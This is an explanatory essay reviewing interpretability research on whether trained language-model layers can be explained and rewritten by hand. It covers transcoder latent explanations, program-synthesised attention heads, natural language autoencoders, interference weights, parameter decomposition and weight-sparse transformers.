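Larger transcoders need more specific explanations. Anthropic's transcoder with 10 million latents, about 88 of which were active on a token, would need explanations with 99.999% specificity to break even. If a latent is active on one token in 1,000, its explanation has to exclude nearly all the other 999, so a label that fits one token in 100 is ten times too broad.

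### Broad labels, weak simulators and poor units

The way researchers generate explanations may encourage broad labels. In the Pythia experiment, the explainer received passages where a latent was active, but no near misses where it was inactive. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a public collection of labels, where one latent was labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states" although its strongest activations were always on the word "forever". A simulator using that label would probably also mark "permanent". The paper's new method labelled the latent "forever". *Semantic Regexes* (2025) replaces free text with a small formal language that can specify an exact token, any form of a word or a whole topic, and can restrict a label to a context. A label can also be too narrow. For example, "stop after don't" avoids false alarms but misses "won't stop".

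A larger simulator hardly helped in EleutherAI's Gemma experiment. Llama 3.1 70B found 44% of active latents, compared with 42% for the 8B model. Fine-tuning the 8B model on the task improved its specificity but reduced the share it found to 28%. Including a score for each explanation's quality in the prompt helped most, raising the share to 58%, so part of the problem was that the simulator had no information about which explanations were reliable. Both experiments used Llama models from 2024, and today's much stronger models might do better with the same explanations.

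The choice of units also affects the scores. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues searched one layer of GPT-2 XL for directions that were easy to explain, and these averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Transcoder latents seem to be good units by this standard, since *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports more accurate explanations for them than for autoencoder latents, even at weak activations. But that advantage wasn't enough for Pythia's transcoder, which failed, as did its autoencoder. Some latents may also be products of a single training run, like many of those in the largest transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski compared.

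### Explanations that a computer can run

An explanation written as a program can be run directly, without a simulator to interpret it. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used programs to predict attention patterns, which replacement models normally copy from the original model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of where each attention head attends in simple stories and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the pattern from the text. This cost about $150 for four models with 1,664 heads in total.

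To compare a program with a head, Hayes and colleagues took the smaller and the larger of the two attention weights for each token, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If the head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the program gives them 1 and 0, the score is (0.8 + 0)/(1 + 0.2), or 67%. The best programs averaged 69% for GPT-2 small and 79% for Llama-3B, although the appendix gives 61% for GPT-2. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program had been written for a different head. A person could read the chosen program, but the researchers found it by searching a library, not by working out what that head does.

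Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs increased perplexity (e raised to the loss) by as little as 16%, a rise in loss of about 0.15. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs worked better than deleting them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the results of replacing and deleting were indistinguishable up to about a quarter of the heads.

Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-matched heads first, and many of these attend mainly to the first token and may contribute little. Replacing up to 30–40% of heads didn't noticeably hurt performance on question-answering tests, but deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them until roughly half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's were gone. Their conclusion that the method can almost completely capture the role of up to 30–40% of heads is therefore too strong.

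The result is still better than the one for Pythia's MLP layer, but the task was easier. A program determines only which tokens a head attends to, and trained weights still determine what information it copies from them. Many attention patterns, such as "look at the first token", are also simple to write in code, while a program for detecting sarcasm would be much harder to write.

### Longer descriptions, one activation at a time

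One sentence may be too short to explain a neuron. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) described neurons in vision models as weighted combinations of several concepts, which more than tripled the ablation scores of earlier explanations. It also found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small part of its causal effect, so an explanation based on them can miss most of what the neuron does.

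Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried much longer texts in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in up to 500 tokens, and another to rebuild the vector from that description. The rebuilt vectors explained 60–80% of the variance in the originals. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced this only slightly, so the two copies don't seem to rely on a hidden code. Summarizing the descriptions in two or three sentences reduced it substantially.

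Editing a description sometimes changes the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description of its activation to be about a mouse, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference to the activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. But replacing the activation outright with the vector rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on the older Haiku 3.5. A hand-written part would have to work as an outright replacement.

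Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a true description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the right description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56–64% of the time, where chance is 50%. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that long training kept improving reconstruction while the descriptions became less useful for some purposes, such as identifying when a book was written. One possible reason is that repeating the input text word for word would also allow good reconstruction.

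Natural language autoencoders describe a model's state at one point, not the computation that produced it. Hao therefore proposed a natural language transcoder in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*. The first version describes the total change that all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B make to the residual stream. The changes rebuilt from these descriptions explained 50% of the variance and gave the same most likely next token as the original 29.5% of the time. In an audit of 100 descriptions, 48 contained a plausible prediction for the context and 48 were right about which tokens the layers had promoted or suppressed. Only 20 passed both checks, slightly fewer than the 23 expected if the two were unrelated.

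This starts from the change the layers have already made, not from their input, so despite its name it isn't yet a transcoder in the earlier sense. A rewrite would need a description, fixed in advance, that predicts the change on new text.

### Telling the causes apart

The Pythia experiment alone can't determine whether the explanations, the simulator, the latents or the length limit was most to blame. Changing one of them at a time would help:

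| Change | Likely cause if the rewritten layer improves a lot |
|---|---|
| Same sentences, much stronger simulator | Weak simulator |
| Sentences of the same length, written with near misses in view | Poor explanations |
| Explanations of a page instead of a sentence | Limit of short descriptions |
| Only latents that reappear in several training runs | Poor units |

For the last comparison, the rewritten and original latents have to account for the same share of the layer's output each time. Otherwise, a small set could score well just because most of the layer is left unchanged. Including artificial latents with known rules, such as one that is active exactly on "forever", would also help. If a simulator given the correct rule still can't reach 99.99% specificity, better explanations won't make the method work.

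In a similar check on explainers, a method described by Atkinson and Feucht recovered 88% of the known descriptions of artificial text detectors, although it could draw on texts from the same dataset. Explainers can apparently find a simple description when one exists, which is weak evidence that many real latents don't have one. The evidence that labels are too broad is stronger, because the explainer's examples included no near misses and the measured specificity was far too low.

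Even a successful simulation would leave out much of what a person would have to write by hand. The simulator takes the original text as input, while the layer it replaces takes the activations of earlier layers. If someone erased "Copenhagen" from those activations, the simulated latents would stay the same. The simulator also relies on facts it learned in training. Given the explanation "mentions of the Danish capital", Llama can mark "Copenhagen" only because it has already learned that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark, and nobody has written down how it retrieves that fact.

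## Can the trained weights themselves be split into parts a person could write?

A written explanation describes when a latent is active, but a hand-written network also needs weights that connect the latents to one another. Measuring these connections in the trained network and copying them would be easiest, but superposition makes this unreliable because some of the measured connections are accidental. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by splitting the trained weights into parts that are easier to explain, and by training networks that have very few weights.

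### Accidental connections

When features share dimensions, the connections between them also get mixed together, and some of them are accidental. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these accidental connections interference weights.

Suppose a layer writes three features into two dimensions: A along (1, 0), B along (0.6, 0.8) and C along (0.6, −0.8). Three later neurons each have one job. P should respond to A with a strength of 1, Q to B with a strength of 0.5 and R to C with a strength of 1. Each neuron reads along the direction of its own feature, scaled by that strength. The dot products give the connections that a researcher would measure:

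| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.28 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.14 | 1 |

The useful connections are on the diagonal. The weakest, from B to Q, is 0.5, while three of the accidental ones are 0.6, so any threshold that keeps all the useful connections also keeps three that serve no purpose. The network can tolerate these because, with a bias of −0.6, P stays at 0 when only B or only C is active at size 1 and still gives 0.4 for A.

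Suppose someone writes a copy in which every feature has its own dimension. If they copy only the connections above 0.55, Q has no input. If they copy all nine, the neurons behave as before, but the writer has transcribed numbers without knowing which ones matter. If they copy only the diagonal, the copy is easy to explain but no longer makes the original's mistakes. When B and C are both active, the original P gives 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6 even though A is absent, while the diagonal copy gives 0.

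Olah and his co-authors mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Someone studying adversarial examples would need a copy of the network that includes these accidental weights. Olah and his co-authors think alignment researchers can probably ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

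They also offer two definitions for separating real weights from accidental ones. One compares each measured weight with the weight the network would have if it had room for every feature. The other removes the weight and checks whether the loss rises. Both require a lot of computation, since 10 million latents have 100 trillion possible connections. Training a toy model twice suggested another way to tell the weights apart, because only the real ones agreed between the two runs. But in a harder toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds overlapped in size, as they do in the table.

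*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), an Anthropic note, found helpful and harmful weights of every size in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. The model's largest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. The model has 2.9 million parameters, but writing out every connection between its tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs gives about 331 million connections. Removing the 70% of these connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

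Even after filtering, too many connections remain for a person to write. Turner and his co-authors estimate from a sample that 2.4% of the connections provide 90% of the total benefit. That is still about 8 million connections, almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. They conclude that better filtering won't solve the problem and that researchers need better units to connect.

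### How parameter decomposition works

Parameter decomposition looks for those units in the weights. It splits a network's trained weights into components that add up to the originals, are each simple, and are mostly unnecessary on any one input. Here is a table of weights that doubles two numbers, split into two components:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Component 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
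| Component 2 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Component 1 adds the two inputs and writes the total to both outputs. Component 2 subtracts the second input from the first, and writes the result to the first output and its negative to the second. For the input (3, 3), component 1 gives (6, 6) and component 2 gives (0, 0). For (2, −2), component 2 gives (4, −4) and component 1 gives (0, 0). If the network only receives inputs like these two, it needs just one component for each input, whereas it would need both of the original non-zero weights. With other inputs, the original weights might be the better split, so the right components depend on the data as well as the weights.

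Both components are rank one, meaning each reads from a single direction and writes to a single direction. A 768 by 3,072 table of weights has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one component needs only 3,840 numbers.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in the same paper as the field's 50-neuron test network. Each APD component was as large as the whole network, so 1,000 components of a model with 67 million parameters would need 67 billion numbers. APD used gradients to estimate which components mattered on an input, and kept a fixed number of them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) criticized both choices, because gradient estimates are often poor and keeping a badly chosen number of components leads to the wrong ones.

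The new method, SPD, used rank-one components and trained a second network to predict how far each one could be removed on each input. It then removed random amounts of the components predicted to be unnecessary and checked whether the output stayed the same. In a test on a toy model with five known directions, SPD had 20 components available. Goodfire, the research company behind this work, reports that SPD found the five directions and shrank the other 15 components to almost nothing.

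Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, replaced some of the random removals with the most damaging ones a search could find. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. They also added a penalty on components that are active often, because some SPD-style components did two unrelated jobs.

VPD needs to search for damaging combinations because components can cancel, like the two attention heads that pushed the score for "London" in opposite directions. Removing only one of them changes the output, even though removing both may not, so VPD has to count both as important. The search also prevents VPD from creating a separate component for every training example. Each such component would reproduce its own example perfectly, but several switched on together would disrupt one another's outputs.

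### Ten thousand parts of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. They left out the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back, and split the other 24 weight tables into 38,912 rank-one components. Most of these weren't needed, since only 9,972 had an average importance above one in a million in the main run. About 205 were in use at a typical position in the text.

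Bushnaq and colleagues also repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many components available. Every run used between 6,500 and 7,000 components, counting only those that were active at least once per million tokens. Transcoders trained on the same model used more latents whenever more were available. The stable count is good evidence that the number of parts reflects something about the network, though they report this comparison for only one language model.

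At one an hour, a person could study 10,000 components in about five years. But those components contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which tables they come from, while the 24 original tables contain about 28 million. The decomposition organizes the weights without much reducing the number of values, so someone writing them by hand would still need a rule that produces each component's two directions.

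The components also lose some of the model's performance when only the important ones stay:

| Components in use | Loss | Same loss as the original after |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | all of its training |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% of training |
| Unimportant ones reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

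With only the important components, the right word typically gets about 79% of its original probability. This is a good result for replacing every layer at once, given that using an autoencoder to replace GPT-4's activations at a single point made the model only as good as one trained with 10% of the compute.

The worst-case results are much less reassuring. Bushnaq and colleagues ran a program that adjusted the components marked as unimportant to damage the output as much as possible. It had to use one setting per component for a whole batch of text, so it couldn't tailor the damage to each passage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens could have a divergence of at most 10.8, so removing supposedly unimportant components can make the model's predictions far worse than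 uniform guessing.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a search can always combine many tiny accidental effects into a large one. They admit that they don't know how much robustness is enough. This uncertainty matters to someone rewriting the network by hand, who would explain components on different inputs and then put them all in one network. Random removals do only moderate damage, so most combinations are probably safe, but there is no guarantee that the writer's combination is.

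### Do the parts explain the computation?

One case study follows how the model predicts ">" after "< u , v". Attention in the first layers carries information about the opening bracket forward, and later MLP layers use it to predict the matching closing bracket. Removing two late components from the original model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046 and raised the probabilities of other closing marks.

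The full account of this single prediction has 158 components. Bushnaq and colleagues could shorten it to 14 by removing the rest entirely, but the short version failed when the search could switch parts of the removed components back on. Testing only with complete removal would also have led someone to leave out an essential attention layer. Without that layer's outputs, the original model's probability for ">" fell to 0.015, but removing the same outputs from the 158-component account left the probability near 1 as long as all the unimportant components were also off.

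VPD makes progress on attention, which replacement models mostly copy from the original. In one layer, two components that are active on almost every token together direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing one of them greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other components had little effect. A person could describe this behaviour once, without dividing it among the heads.

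The accounts are still not programs that someone could run. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their graphs show how strongly one component influenced another on a given input, but can't be used to calculate the output without the original model. Even if we know what each component reads and writes, we still need to know how components combine inside neurons. Suppose one component contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes −3. The neuron would output 2 for the first alone and 0 for the second alone, which add up to 2, but it outputs 0 when it receives both.

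It is also unclear whether components should add up to the trained weights at all. In an example from Olah and colleagues, a network doubles two features that it stores in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each doubling had its own component with a weight of 2, the components would add up to 4, so the decomposition has to treat both doublings as one component. That may be acceptable here, but Olah and colleagues argue that it looks less natural when two computations share only some of a weight.

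The closest this work comes to hand-writing is an edit by Bushnaq and colleagues. They chose a component that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and replaced the direction it writes with one that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The researchers call their example cherry-picked, and a small add-on trained on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. Still, a person set one of the component's two directions from an understanding of what the component does. The hand-writing test would require replacing both directions with ones that restore the model's original behaviour, whereas this edit was meant to change it.

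In their forum post about the paper, the VPD team described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". A commenter doubted that transformers, except perhaps small ones, are sparse enough for the method to explain them fully. Decomposing large models also takes vast amounts of compute, according to Vigouroux and Sharkey in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. (Sharkey also worked on VPD.) They propose splitting up only the parts that handle chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large component. That would suit someone who wants to rewrite one mechanism, but not someone who wants to rewrite the whole network.

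### Training networks with few weights

The alternative is to train a network that is easier to write out. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the work Leo Gao pointed to when he defended full understanding as a goal. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every table to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

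They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task with every other part fixed at its average output. At equal overall loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones. In his summary of the paper, Gao stresses that these circuits apply to a whole task, unlike a graph of a single prompt.

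One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections and works like this:

- detector = positive on either kind of quotation mark
- type = positive on a double mark, negative on a single one
- at the end of the string, attend to the token with a high detector value and copy its type
- a positive copy gives a double mark, and a negative one gives a single mark

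A person could write this by hand, but the main parts of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which serve purposes outside this task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a follow-up, uses an automated process to look for explanations of individual weights across all of the training text.

Another circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. With invented numbers, one open bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested long lists and found that both the model and ordinary models of similar ability make this mistake.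 A copy written from this explanation would fail where the original fails, unlike ARC's hand-built networks and many of the circuits in GPT-2.

These examples come from three tasks that Gao and colleagues chose because they seemed simple, and the team spent about a day on each circuit. Making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team has had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. It considers sparse models very inefficient to train and run, and doesn't expect them ever to match the best ordinary models.

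### Are the small circuits the real ones?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on three language tasks. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of them, and the result was weaker on the third. Drori then set a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes.

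The search can also find a small, readable circuit that follows a rule the model doesn't use. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", the next word should match the gender of the first name. Drori used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model chose correctly 81% of the time, but many of the circuits from 77 successful searches were almost never correct.

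Drori blames the search rather than sparse training, and Gao's settings might have given him better results. He replaced removed parts with zero instead of their averages, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful. A commenter from the parameter decomposition project had seen similar problems and recommended random or adversarial removals, as in VPD. Checking the circuits this way would probably make them larger, and nobody yet knows whether sparse models would keep their advantage.

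Even a faithful circuit explains only the sparse model, not the ordinary one people use. To connect them, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP layer. They trained the pair so that a calculation could start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same predictions. The results are preliminary, and the sparse model is another trained replacement, which might compute the right activations differently from the ordinary model.

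Of the two approaches, sparse training comes closer to producing something a person could write. Its bracket circuit has four connections, while VPD needed 158 components to explain one bracket in an ordinary model. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't a fair measure of either method, but they suggest how much of the simplicity comes from choosing a network that was easy to explain. A more direct test would be to replace the sparse circuit with four handwritten connections, pass the result to the ordinary model through a bridge, and see whether the model still closes its lists correctly.
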